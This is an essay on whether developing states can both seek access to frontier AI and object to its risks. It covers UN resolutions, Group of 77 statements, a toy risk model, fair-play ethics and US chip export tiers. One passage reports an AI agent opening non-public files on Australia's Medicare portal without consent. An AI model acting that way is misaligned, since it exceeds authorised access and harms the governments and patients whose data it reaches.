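# Can developing states demand access to frontier AI and object to the risks it imposes on them?

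## The two demands developing states make

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Few companies can build such systems, and the advanced chips, data centres and skills they need are mainly in the United States and China, as Chatham House noted in *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Governments elsewhere ask for a larger share of the technology, and many also ask for protection from the harm it might do to their people. Poorer countries have pressed both demands at the United Nations since 2024. It is not obvious that a state can make both without contradicting itself.

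"Developing states" here means the countries that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income. This definition only loosely matches diplomatic practice. The Group of 77, the bloc that usually speaks for developing countries at the UN, includes rich states such as Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Uruguay, which delivered the bloc's AI statements in 2026, is also high-income by the Bank's measure. China, one of the two countries where frontier AI is made, joins the statements too, so they are issued in the name of "the Group of 77 and China".

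A minister who asks for "access to AI" might want any of several things, and the official texts often don't specify which. One is compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Another is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model. A third is hosted access, in which the model stays on its provider's servers and customers use it remotely. The provider can monitor customers and cut them off, as the suspension of foreign access in June 2026 showed. A fourth is open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and nobody can recall once downloaded.

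The protection demand rests on the idea of an imposed risk, a chance of harm that one party's activity creates for others who had no say in it. Pollution is a familiar example. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI raised this concern about AI in September 2024, according to *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a policy brief from South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. The body warned that a handful of developers might end up governing AI while its effects fall on people who have no say in the decisions. Its own report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, adds that whole parts of the world have had no place in international talks on AI governance.

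### The demand for access

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), or resolution 78/311, is almost entirely about access. Capacity-building is help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI. China introduced the draft, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024), and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024. The Assembly resolves to bridge the AI divide between and within countries, and encourages richer members to offer training, joint laboratories, technical assistance and technology. But the technology is to be transferred "on mutually agreed terms", so its owner can refuse. The Assembly also only "encourages" and "calls upon" states to act, and its resolutions generally do not bind them.

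Governments became more specific later that year in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, a set of commitments on non-military digital technology. Its AI paragraphs, which the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reproduces in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, name things a country could receive: open models, open training data and affordable compute. Governments also asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways to fund capacity-building.

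In February 2026 India hosted the fourth in a series of global AI summits, and the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The resulting declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) is about access throughout. An Indian embassy's copy lists 89 endorsing countries and organisations, though Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. The endorsers include Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Kenya and Rwanda, as well as the United States, China and Russia. A text that all of these states can endorse is unlikely to require much of any of them, and this one requires little. The endorsers recognise that affordable AI resources matter to every country and "take note" of a voluntary, non-binding Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, but none of them promises to supply chips.

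The bloc's own statements are better evidence of what developing countries want when they don't need American agreement. On 8 May 2026, in talks preparing for a UN meeting in Geneva, the Group of 77 (2026) called for better access to data, computing resources and "foundational models" (large general-purpose models that others can adapt), on equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory terms. It said that developing countries must not remain "mere consumers" of AI. It also objected to measures that restrict flows of technology and, although it named no country or policy, export controls on AI chips plainly fit that description. Five days later the Group of 77 (2026) asked for technology "on concessional and preferential terms", meaning better terms than the market offers, which goes well beyond the mutually agreed terms of 2024.

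The Geneva meeting itself, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. There the Group of 77 (2026) set out four priorities:

- permanent capacity-building
- voluntary financing for it
- a Dialogue that connects policy talks with practical cooperation
- better coordination inside the UN

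The bloc proposed to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. It wants to shape and govern AI as well as use it, out of a worry about dependence. The think tank South Centre warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that poorer countries may settle into relying on foreign systems, including some trained on their own national data. Some kinds of access could deepen that dependence.

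How far behind are they? The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* put the share of internet users who use ChatGPT at about 24% in high-income countries. The share was roughly 6% in upper-middle-income countries, 5% in lower-middle-income countries and under 1% in low-income countries. These are shares of people already online. In low-income countries most people are not, so the gap per head of population is wider still. ChatGPT is only one product, of course, and some of the difference could reflect people using something else. Probably not much of it reflects Chinese alternatives: a RAND analysis that Third World Network cites found that American models took some 93% of visits to the main language-model sites in August 2025, and Chinese models around 6%. (That analysis counts website traffic, so it misses AI that people reach inside other apps.)

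The gap in compute is starker. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted 32 countries in 2025 that host data centres specialised for AI, about one in six of the world's states. A country that hosts a data centre does not necessarily control it. Two networks of civil-society groups from developing countries claim, in a statement described in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. This figure comes from campaigners and deserves some caution, but like the Oxford count, it suggests that AI compute is highly concentrated. All these numbers are more than a year old or undated, and will have changed since.

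### The demand for protection

The protection demand appears in most of the same texts, but much less prominently. UN General Assembly resolution 78/311 makes the access demand clearly but barely makes the protection demand. The word "risks" occurs in two of its fifteen operative paragraphs. The first lists minimising AI's risks among the aims of cooperation, and the second advises governments to weigh benefits against risks when they scale up tools such as open-source AI. The preamble recognises that AI systems built or used without adequate safeguards could be dangerous, and the resolution encourages governments to counteract racism, discrimination and other algorithmic bias. It asks companies to help with capacity-building and with removing the barriers that keep people from AI's benefits, but it places no safety requirements on those who develop AI systems. It does not cover military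 AI.

The Global Digital Compact comes closer to making both demands. In it, governments acknowledge "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", and commit themselves to transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI systems. They also call on standards bodies to write standards that uphold safety, and agree to set up an independent scientific panel to assess risks and opportunities. These measures offer protection through better information and shared standards, but do not limit what a developer may build.

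By contrast, the New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "risk", and its short passage on security relies on industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks". Less than three months later, the Group of 77, several of whose members had endorsed the declaration, stated that voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks. The two positions are hard to reconcile without considering the participants from outside the Group who were also in New Delhi in February.

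The Group of 77 statement of 8 May is the clearest case of both demands in one document. The Group referred to "profound risks" and asked for safeguards, but it had fairly specific harms in mind. In European law, "systemic risk" refers to large-scale harm from the most capable models, but the Group used the phrase in a passage on algorithmic bias, opaque systems, surveillance and manipulation. It wanted safeguards against discrimination, bias, exclusion and "other potential harms".

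On 13 May the Group of 77 went further, calling for stronger accountability for technology companies for the harm they cause. It warned of job losses where social protection is weak, and objected that AI's consumption of energy, water and minerals could leave the Global South with a disproportionate share of the burden. This last complaint is almost a textbook objection to an imposed burden. The Group was also concerned that poorer countries may lack the capacity to meet safety standards that others write. It said talk of accountability and oversight is meaningful only if it comes with concrete help to close the divide.

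By July the emphasis had shifted heavily towards access. The Group's Geneva statement has only one short paragraph on safety, which ends with a request for support so that all countries can apply the principles.

None of the three statements mentions catastrophic risk, the chance of deaths or disruption on a very large scale, for instance from an AI-assisted weapon or a system that escapes human control. The subject was well known at the time. According to the IISD, the UN's new scientific panel presented its first report in Geneva and warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growth. Before the meeting, Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, told UN News that AI was approaching or surpassing human abilities in many domains (*Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). The Group of 77 did cite the panel's report, but for its findings on how concentrated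 AI capability is and how unevenly countries share in it.

The meeting's official outcome has a similar emphasis. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technologies office (ODET), lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, provided governments weigh it against the risks; persistent divides; human rights, especially the protection of children; and the need for cooperation. Catastrophic harm is not among them. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* also stresses the move from access towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI.

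Developing states demand protection from catastrophe much less often than they demand access, at least when they speak together. This doesn't mean they don't care about it, because a bloc statement contains only what every member can accept, and one party to these statements is a frontier AI power with its own reasons to avoid talk of limits. Individual governments may go further than the bloc does. According to the UN transcript of the Geneva session on safe AI, Costa Rica made a modest proposal about risk, calling for shared terminology and comparable risk classifications before the next Dialogue in 2027. Governments with no seat where others discuss extreme risks, an exclusion the UN advisory body described, have also had less occasion to take a position on them. Tech Policy Press' *The world doesn’t need another UN AI declaration. It needs architecture* proposes a standing UN mechanism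 on catastrophic and frontier risks, in which governments and researchers from the "Global Majority" would help write the risk frameworks instead of inheriting them from AI companies or Northern institutions. This proposal comes from outside these governments, so it is evidence only of what some people think they should want.

A recent incident shows how AI can impose a risk across a border. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out sequences of actions on computers by itself, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government had not agreed to a foreign company's system entering a public service, and did not learn of it until September. Opening files is far from a catastrophe, and a case from a rich country does not show how often such incidents happen in poor ones. But the same thing could happen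 in a poor country, even one with no AI industry or hardly any AI users, because an agent can reach a health portal in Accra over the same internet.

It is puzzling that a state would call AI dangerous and also ask for more of it. Much of what the Group of 77 complains about poses no difficulty, because exclusion is a harm that access can cure. The difficulty comes with harms like the Australian one, and with worse ones, where a system harms people who never chose to have anything to do with it. More chips, models and skills in more countries would seem to put more people in a position to cause such harm, by accident or on purpose, and to bring more money to the companies racing ahead. A government that takes the danger seriously ought, on the face of it, to want less of the technology everywhere, including at home, and one that doesn't seems to have little ground for objecting when others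 build it.

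## Whether the two demands contradict each other

A state that makes both demands may face three charges of contradicting itself, and it might be guilty of one but not the others. The practical charge is that access adds to the danger, so a state that gets it increases the risks it objects to. The consent charge is that whoever takes the benefits of a technology accepts its risks. The complicity charge is that customers pay the developers, and so help to create the thing they object to.

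The two demands are logically consistent, since every country could conceivably use AI systems that are safe. The worry is that satisfying one demand would defeat the purpose of the other, or that a state that makes one loses the right to make the other.

### What access does to the risk

The practical charge has considerable merit. Harm from AI can cross borders, as it did in the Australian case, so a developing state that obtains access slightly increases the danger to its neighbours, and their access increases the danger to it. If the whole bloc obtains access, each member gets the benefits of its own access but is exposed to the added risk from every member's.

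Whether that is a bad bargain depends on how large the risks and benefits are, and a toy model helps show which ones matter. Imagine a group of identical developing states. Even if none of them has access, there is some chance of an AI catastrophe, because the leading countries are building the technology anyway. Each state that gains access raises that chance slightly. A catastrophe would hurt every state equally, with or without access. Access brings a state ordinary benefits, such as better diagnosis in rural clinics. It also reduces the everyday damage that AI does at home, for instance because local engineers can use it to find holes in hospital software before criminals do.

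Suppose a catastrophe is, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines it, an event or set of related events that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Let n be the number of states in the group and k the number that have access. The probability of catastrophe is then p₀ + δk, where p₀ is the background risk and δ (delta) is the risk that each grant of access adds. Each state loses L in a catastrophe. Access is worth b in ordinary benefits and d in reduced local damage.

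For a state that thinks only about itself, access is worthwhile if b + d > δL, where δL is its own share of the extra danger it creates. If all n states get access together, each still receives b + d but bears the extra danger that all n create, so they all gain only if b + d > nδL.

Between these two thresholds, each state does better with access whatever the others do, so each has good reason to ask for it. But if they all get it, they all end up worse off than if none had it. Overfishing has the same structure, since each boat gains by catching more but the fleet as a whole depletes the fish stock.

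In an example where L = 1,000 in arbitrary units, n = 130 (roughly the number of developing states), b + d = 5 and p₀ = 2%, each state's expected loss from the background risk is 2% of 1,000, or 20, before any state in the group has access. Apart from n, these figures are invented. If δ is 0.001%, joint access raises the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 2.13%. This adds 1.3 to each state's expected loss, less than the 5 it receives, so all of them gain. If δ is 0.01%, joint access raises the chance to 3.3% and adds 13 to each state's expected loss, so all of them are worse off.

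| What a state can expect | δ = 0.001% | δ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| No state in the group has access | −20 | −20 |
| It alone has access | −15.01 | −15.1 |
| All 130 have access | −16.3 | −28 |
| The other 129 have access and it does not | −21.29 | −32.9 |

A state does better with access than without it, whether or not the others have it. But when every state gets access for that reason, they end up at −28 (right-hand column) instead of −20.

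The background loss of 20 explains much of what looks odd about the two demands. It falls on a state with or without access. If nobody had built frontier AI, the state would be at 0, which beats every figure in the table. So it can wish that the technology did not exist, prefer having access to going without, and be entirely consistent. A village that fought the building of a dam upstream can still ask for a connection to its electricity, since going without would not lower the water behind the dam. (A state whose benefits came to 25 would be glad on balance that AI exists. It could complain only that the developers should have built it more safely.)

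p₀, the danger frontier AI already poses, appears in neither condition, so it has no bearing on whether a state should want access. Only δ, the danger that access adds, matters. People disagree widely about p₀. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström puts the current risk of extinction in double-digit percentages. *AI and the falling sky*, written by ethicists, some of them at African universities, argues that talk of existential risk distracts from more immediate matters, including a fair distribution of AI's risks and benefits. A government could agree with either side and reach the same decision about access, provided it thought δ was small.

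A large p₀ does make the protection demand more urgent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which pooled the judgments of 272 experts, notes that many frameworks for governing risk would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". At 10%, the background loss in the example would be 100 instead of 20, far more than the 5 that access brings.

So the practical charge depends on δ. With these numbers, joint access breaks even at a δ of about 0.0038%, while a single state goes on gaining until δ reaches 0.5%. Between those values, each state gains from its own access but the states lose if they all have it. This range spans a factor of 130, which is the number of states. The two values in the table are only a factor of ten apart and lie on opposite sides of the joint break-even point, and probably nobody can estimate the marginal risk of access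 to within a factor of ten. That risk must also vary a great deal with the kind of access, and is presumably much higher for weights that cannot be recalled once released than for a hosted model that can be monitored and shut off. For some of what the Group of 77 wants, such as help for regulators in applying safety standards, δ may well be zero or negative.

Governments without AI laboratories also have to rely on other people's estimates of δ. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues that, for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. A health ministry in a low-income country would get its estimates from the companies that sell the systems or the governments that restrict them, and both have an interest in what those estimates are.

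The toy model also assumes that states care only about the average outcome, and many people don't think about disasters this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives an example. Anyone who goes by expected deaths must prefer a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die to a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, which rules out being especially careful about large disasters. Raising L represents a more careful government. At δ = 0.001%, joint access would still be worth having if L were three times as large, since the expected loss from the extra risk would be 3.9 against a benefit of 5. At four times, the expected loss would be 5.2, which is more than the benefit. A poor country might instead accept more risk for the same benefit because it needs the benefit more.

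How well a government can answer the practical charge depends on whom it speaks for. A minister speaking only for her own country can fairly say that refusing access would achieve almost nothing and leave the country at −32.9 instead of −28. The Group of 77 cannot so easily say this, because it asks for access on behalf of all its members. It is asking for the row in which everyone has access, and if δ is 0.01%, that row makes every member worse off. Its demand would then be self-defeating, even though no member would be foolish to want access. Unlike a lone state, however, a bloc can address this problem by asking for the kinds of access that carry little marginal risk and by having its members agree on safeguards among themselves.

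The arithmetic also creates a problem for countries that already have frontier AI. Suppose that δ is 0.01% and only 30 of the 130 states get access. Every state bears an extra loss of 3, so the 30 still gain 2 each overall, while the other 100 lose 3 each. Any group of fewer than 50 states can gain this way at the expense of the rest. Rich countries are in much the same position. They could be right to tell others to stay out because wider access would be self-defeating, but the same reasoning gives them grounds to cut back their own use or compensate those who go without. They might answer that they guard their systems better and so have a lower δ, which may be true of some of them.

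### Whether taking the benefits means accepting the risk

Governments have not generally signed anything that accepts a chance of catastrophe, so the consent charge works only if taking a benefit can create an obligation. The principle of fair play is one account of how it could. Political philosophers use it to explain why citizens who never agreed to obey the law might still have a duty to obey it. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, credits the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart with the first concise statement of the principle. Hart held that people who restrict their liberty according to the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from their restraint.

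John Rawls added conditions under which someone who accepts the benefits of a cooperative scheme owes it to the others to do his part and not free ride. The scheme must be just and benefit everyone in it, its advantages must depend on nearly everyone cooperating, and cooperation must require some sacrifice from each person. It must also be possible to enjoy the benefits without contributing.

The fair-play version of the consent charge would be that AI is a scheme whose burden is risk. People in rich countries live with that risk and enjoy the products, so, on this argument, a developing state that wants the products should live with the risk too and stop complaining about it.

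Robert Nozick rejected the whole principle because he thought people cannot put others in their debt just by handing out benefits. He imagined that your 364 adult neighbours set up a public address system and assign everyone, including you, a day to play records and tell stories over it. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. Nozick thought you surely don't owe them your day when it comes, since you might prefer to keep it and go without the entertainment. If he is right, a country whose patients happen to benefit from a drug discovered with foreign AI owes the developers nothing for it.

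But this doesn't help the developing states much, because they have repeatedly asked for access, in writing, at the United Nations. Simmons distinguishes benefits that a person merely receives from benefits that he accepts, and illustrates acceptance with a well. A neighbourhood with foul water votes to dig one. Jones votes against it, says he wants nothing to do with it and pays nothing. Once the well is working, he takes water home from it every night. Jones never consented to the scheme, but it seems clear that he now owes his neighbours a contribution. A government that lobbies for chips and models is more like Jones than like the person at the window.

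The case therefore meets fair play's requirement of acceptance, but not most of its other requirements. Hart's principle concerns people who restrain themselves for one another's benefit, and frontier developers are not restraining themselves so that Ethiopia can have AI. They compete with one another and charge for what they sell, so a customer who has paid has already done what the arrangement requires.

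Jones owes a share of the digging and the upkeep, but he can still object if the digging cracks the foundations of his house. His share need not be an equal one, since Simmons argues that a person's fair share of the burdens is proportional to the benefits they get. On this view, a state with a tiny part of AI's benefits would owe very little, and it certainly would not have to accept the same chance of catastrophe as the countries that get most of the benefits.

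Some defenders of fair play drop the requirement of acceptance. George Klosko, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes as influential, holds that people can owe their share if the goods are worth the effort of providing them, people can hardly live satisfactory lives without them, and the benefits and burdens are fairly distributed. The World Bank's figures on who uses ChatGPT don't suggest a fair distribution of the benefits. On Klosko's terms, developing states that demand access are partly demanding a fair distribution, which has to exist before anyone can ask them to shoulder the burden.

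The fair-play principle would apply if states and companies agreed on rules for the most dangerous models and a developing state enjoyed the resulting safety while ignoring the rules at home. That state would owe the others compliance, as would any AI developer that ignored the rules. Fair play therefore supports a duty to take part in shared restraint, but not a duty to tolerate the lack of it.

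A simpler argument than the appeal to fair play is that requesting access means tacitly accepting everything that comes with it, but a request made for lack of a tolerable alternative doesn't by itself show such acceptance. John Locke argued similarly that being within a government's territory amounts to tacit consent to its laws. David Hume replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that this is like saying a man consents to a ship captain's authority by staying aboard, when he was carried onto the ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. His staying isn't evidence that he consents, because he has no tolerable alternative. If he then asks for dinner because he would otherwise go hungry, his request doesn't give the captain permission to steer close to the rocks.

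A natural test of whether a state has consented to a risk is what would happen if it refused access. In the example where δ is 0.001%, refusing would remove 5 in benefits and about 0.01 in risk, but the background loss of 20 would stay the same. Accepting access therefore cannot count as consent to the background loss, because it adds only about 0.01 to the state's exposure.

The test shows that the consent charge is partly right, because some risks do depend on the state's answer. If a ministry chooses to run its benefits office on a foreign model, and the seller was honest about how often the model makes mistakes, the ministry accepts the risk of mistakes about claimants. It cannot later describe those mistakes as a risk that foreigners imposed on it. The same is true of the small extra danger that the state's own access creates for itself. The claimants may still have a complaint, but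 it would be against their own government. Agreeing to one model also does not mean agreeing to the next. Häggström points out that if every new release carried a 2% chance of destroying humanity, then after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

Häggström compares AI developers to a taxi driver who proposes to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, but Häggström writes that the head of OpenAI has asked very few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives are at stake.

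Developers do not wrong developing states merely by imposing risks on them without asking. Every motorist slightly raises the risk of death for strangers who never agreed to it, and if each person could veto every risk that others create, hardly anybody could do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk concludes that a right not to bear risks from others has to give way in many cases. It is hard to say which ones, and as Nozick noticed, picking a probability below which the right lapses looks arbitrary. Häggström reaches a similar view of individual consent and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That would be an improvement, but elections in the United States would not give people in Ghana a say.

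The most useful suggestion, described in the same encyclopedia entry, comes from Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk. He proposes that everyone starts with a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right gives way when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving usually meets this condition, because you and I put each other at similar risk when we drive and both of us can get to work. People can also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, as long as the system is fair and leaves each of them better off.

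From a low-income country, frontier AI does not look much like a fair system of risk-taking that benefits those exposed, as Hansson's criterion requires. The country bears the risk without getting most of the benefits, and if it has no frontier developers, it puts nobody at a comparable risk in return. The criterion suggests that this exposure would be more acceptable if the country got more of the benefits, which is the access demand, or faced less risk, which is the protection demand. On this account, a state that makes both demands is asking for a fair arrangement, and it would be odder to make only one.

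In an illustrative case with joint access and a δ of 0.001%, each state has a benefit of 5 and bears a total risk worth 21.3. For the benefits to outweigh the risk, either they would have to exceed 21.3 or the background risk would have to fall from 2% to below 0.37%. If these figures were roughly right, a developing state that won access and then dropped its demand for protection would have settled for far too little.

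If benefits can make a risk acceptable, as Hansson holds, however, then a developing state's objection weakens as it receives more of them. The consent charge therefore keeps some of its force. A state that did very well out of AI could no longer say "you have no right to expose us". It would have to say that the risk was still larger than the benefits could justify, or that the developers could reasonably have lowered it. How large a risk benefits can justify is a matter of judgment. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a chance of extinction of up to 2% from continued AI development, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Other people would set the limit much lower, and no one person's limit settles the matter for everyone else.

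The advantage also has to reach the people who bear the risk. Hansson's criterion applies to individuals, and a government can gain a great deal from AI, such as tax revenue or surveillance capacity, while most of its citizens gain nothing. Giving access to a presidential office and three banks would do little to justify exposing farmers who have never used AI to its risks.

Sharing the benefits of AI also doesn't settle who makes decisions about it. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, identifies who bears a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it, and then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. Without access, people in a developing country bear the risk and get little benefit. With access they also benefit, but they still don't decide how fast the next system arrives or what tests it has to pass. The Group of 77's wish to shape and govern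 AI as well as use it therefore makes sense, since chips and subscriptions would not give its members a part in those decisions.

### Whether customers share the blame

The complicity charge can seem to repeat the practical charge. Customers' money pays for bigger training runs, which may raise the chance of catastrophe. If so, this effect belongs in δ along with misuse and accidents, and the earlier arithmetic covers it. Nobody knows how large the effect is. It is probably small for the poorest countries, where few people use these products, but 130 countries with full access would be a large market. It also depends on the kind of access, because a government that downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to pay its developer.

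But people who make this charge usually also think it is wrong to take part in wrongdoing, even when one's own part makes no measurable difference. Someone who buys ivory cannot excuse himself by saying that the elephant was already dead. By the same reasoning, a government that calls AI companies reckless and then signs a contract with one is paying for the recklessness. It is also helping the company look respectable and tell its investors that the whole world wants its product.

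One answer is that responsibility for a risk lies mainly with whoever decides to create it. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) argues that people who make decisions about an AI system are ethically responsible for the risks those decisions impose on others, and that people who depend on the decisions without any part in them are in danger of domination. The paper's examples are surgical robots and driverless taxis, but the argument carries over to states fairly well. A country that rents access to a model has no part in deciding how the developer trains the next one. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* likewise put primary responsibility for most risks on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. But a government can hardly regulate a company that has no staff, servers or significant sales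 in its territory.

Customers still bear some responsibility, as ivory buyers do even though they didn't shoot the elephant. But nobody needs ivory, whereas a developing state may need AI for its clinics or to defend itself against other people's AI. A state that buys AI for defence is paying for protection from a danger it did not create, much like a shopkeeper who pays off a gang. AI companies are not gangsters, and most of what they sell has nothing to do with defence, but it would be strange to tell the shopkeeper that he lost the right to complain by paying.

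Even a customer who is to blame may have a sound complaint, just as a smoker is right to say that cigarettes kill. A government's hypocrisy might irritate people, but it doesn't affect whether a company's safeguards are good enough, and the company is especially poorly placed to tell its own customers that they may not criticise it. If paying for a dangerous activity makes a government partly responsible, it should press harder for safety and use what little influence it has as a buyer.

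The charge of complicity is justified in some cases. A government that asked for an exemption from safety rules to get models sooner or more cheaply would be asking everyone else to bear more risk for its benefit. It would then have little credibility if it objected when richer countries did the same. China also cannot defend itself as a powerless customer, because its own companies build frontier systems.

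## Chip export controls and country tiers

The United States has tried harder to ration chips than any other kind of access that developing states ask for. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that limited how many advanced AI chips nearly every country could import. The next administration never enforced it, but it remains the most detailed attempt by a leading country to decide how much AI other countries could safely have. The rule that replaced it in November 2026 falls hardest on a few developing states.

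### How the Diffusion Rule worked

*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended mainly on the destination. Lawyers and journalists described the result as three country tiers, with the same treatment for every country in a tier.

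The top tier contained the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and South Korea. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the tier. All 18 allies are rich, so no developing state belonged to this tier.

The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) lists them, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, Haiti and South Sudan. The Bureau kept its policy of normally refusing exports to this tier, on the grounds that military and intelligence services there could use even a small number of chips. The embargoes mostly respond to wars, coups and repression, so some of the world's poorest people live in countries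 that normally cannot buy AI chips for reasons that have little to do with AI.

All other countries were in the middle tier, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. This tier included most developing states, along with Switzerland, Israel and Singapore.

The Bureau counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much calculation a chip can do. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training at the time, has a TPP of about 15,800. Each middle-tier country could install 790 million TPP between 2025 and the end of 2027. The market-research firm TrendForce cites an estimate that this equals 49,901 H100s. The Bureau would normally approve licences up to that limit and refuse them beyond it. The law firm Perkins Coie explains in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*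 that a government could double its country's allowance by giving Washington certain assurances.

This national cap was only one of the routes by which chips could reach a middle-tier country.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any one buyer | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | All other buyers in the country together | 790 million to the end of 2027 | 50,000 |
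| Ordinary licences, with government assurances | The same buyers | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National authorisation | One approved company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal authorisation | Approved companies from the top tier | 7% of the company's own total in any one country | Depends on the company |

Small orders did not count towards the cap, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. Ten universities that each bought 1,699 H100s a year for three years would together have had more chips than the cap allowed, without applying for a licence. Chips owned by authorised data-centre operators did not count either, and several companies in the same country could each hold a national authorisation. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington advisory firm,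 told Khaleej Times that the caps were meant to push companies to seek authorisation, which would let American officials see who was using the chips.

The rule also covered the unpublished weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau would normally refuse permission to send such weights to a middle-tier company. It reasoned that thieves can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, and that a terrorist group with one copy might keep the model's full abilities permanently. An American company could still have put its weights on its own secure servers in Kenya and sold access to Kenyans, because the rule placed no new restriction on hosted access. Washington restricted hosted access by a separate order in June 2026.

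The control on weights also covered models trained abroad. If a Brazilian company had used American chips to train a closed model above the threshold, it would have needed American permission to send the weights to a partner in Argentina. Yet the rule exempted open-weight models, so the company could have published the same weights to the whole world without asking anyone, which is an odd result for a rule about danger. The Bureau defended the exemption on the grounds that nobody was known to have trained an open-weight model on that scale, and that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for the time being.

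### What the cap would have allowed

Colossus, the data centre that xAI built in Memphis, had 200,000 H100 and H200 chips in March 2025. That is four times what a middle-tier country could have installed under its national cap by the end of 2027. An authorised company could have matched Colossus only from the third quarter of 2026, when its allowance would have passed the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security deliberately set these allowances about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need.

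The cap would have kept middle-tier countries behind the leaders, but it would not have stopped them from training models that the Bureau considered dangerous. The Bureau expected models trained with 10²⁶ operations to make it significantly easier to threaten US national security. A middle-tier government that bought its whole allowance of 50,000 H100s and put them in one place could have trained such a model in about 58 days, compared with two weeks for Colossus. This assumes that each H100 sustains 400 trillion operations per second during training, which is a realistic rate.

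Running an existing model takes far fewer chips. If 10 million people in a country of 50 million each got 20 answers a day from a national AI assistant, at 500 tokens per answer (a token is a word or part of a word), the service would have to produce 100 billion tokens a day. If one H100 produces 1,000 tokens per second, about 1,160 chips could do this at a steady rate, and about 3,500, or 7% of the cap, could handle busy hours at three times the average. All these inputs are guesses, and a chip's output varies enormously with the size of the model, but Kaushik similarly thought 50,000 H100s could run a chatbot service for the whole world.

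The cap was the same for every middle-tier country, regardless of population. At the same rate of use, Rwanda, with about 14 million people, would need roughly 1,000 chips, which a single small order would cover. India would need about 100,000, twice its cap, and would have had to rely on authorised operators for the rest. Demand per person could also grow, because AI agents that work for hours produce far more text than a chatbot does. If use per person grew fourteenfold, the imaginary country of 50 million would reach its cap too.

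The cap hardly mattered for the poorest countries, because they could not have afforded to reach it. At around $30,000 each, 50,000 H100s cost $1.5 billion, roughly a tenth of Rwanda's annual GDP.

The tiers would have done little to restrict ordinary use in most developing states, at least at first. They would have slowed frontier training, but few developing states were close to attempting it. They would have restricted developing states' standing most. A company in Nairobi that wanted a large number of chips would have had to ask Washington's permission and accept a place at least one generation behind, while a company in Munich would only have had to sign a certificate. A developing state could not have reached the top tier just by guarding its chips well. The Bureau also required a business environment in which firms would use AI to advance the security and foreign-policy interests that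 the United States shares with its allies. This requirement tested alignment with Washington, so a non-aligned country could have failed it even with faultless customs controls.

### The case for rationing chips

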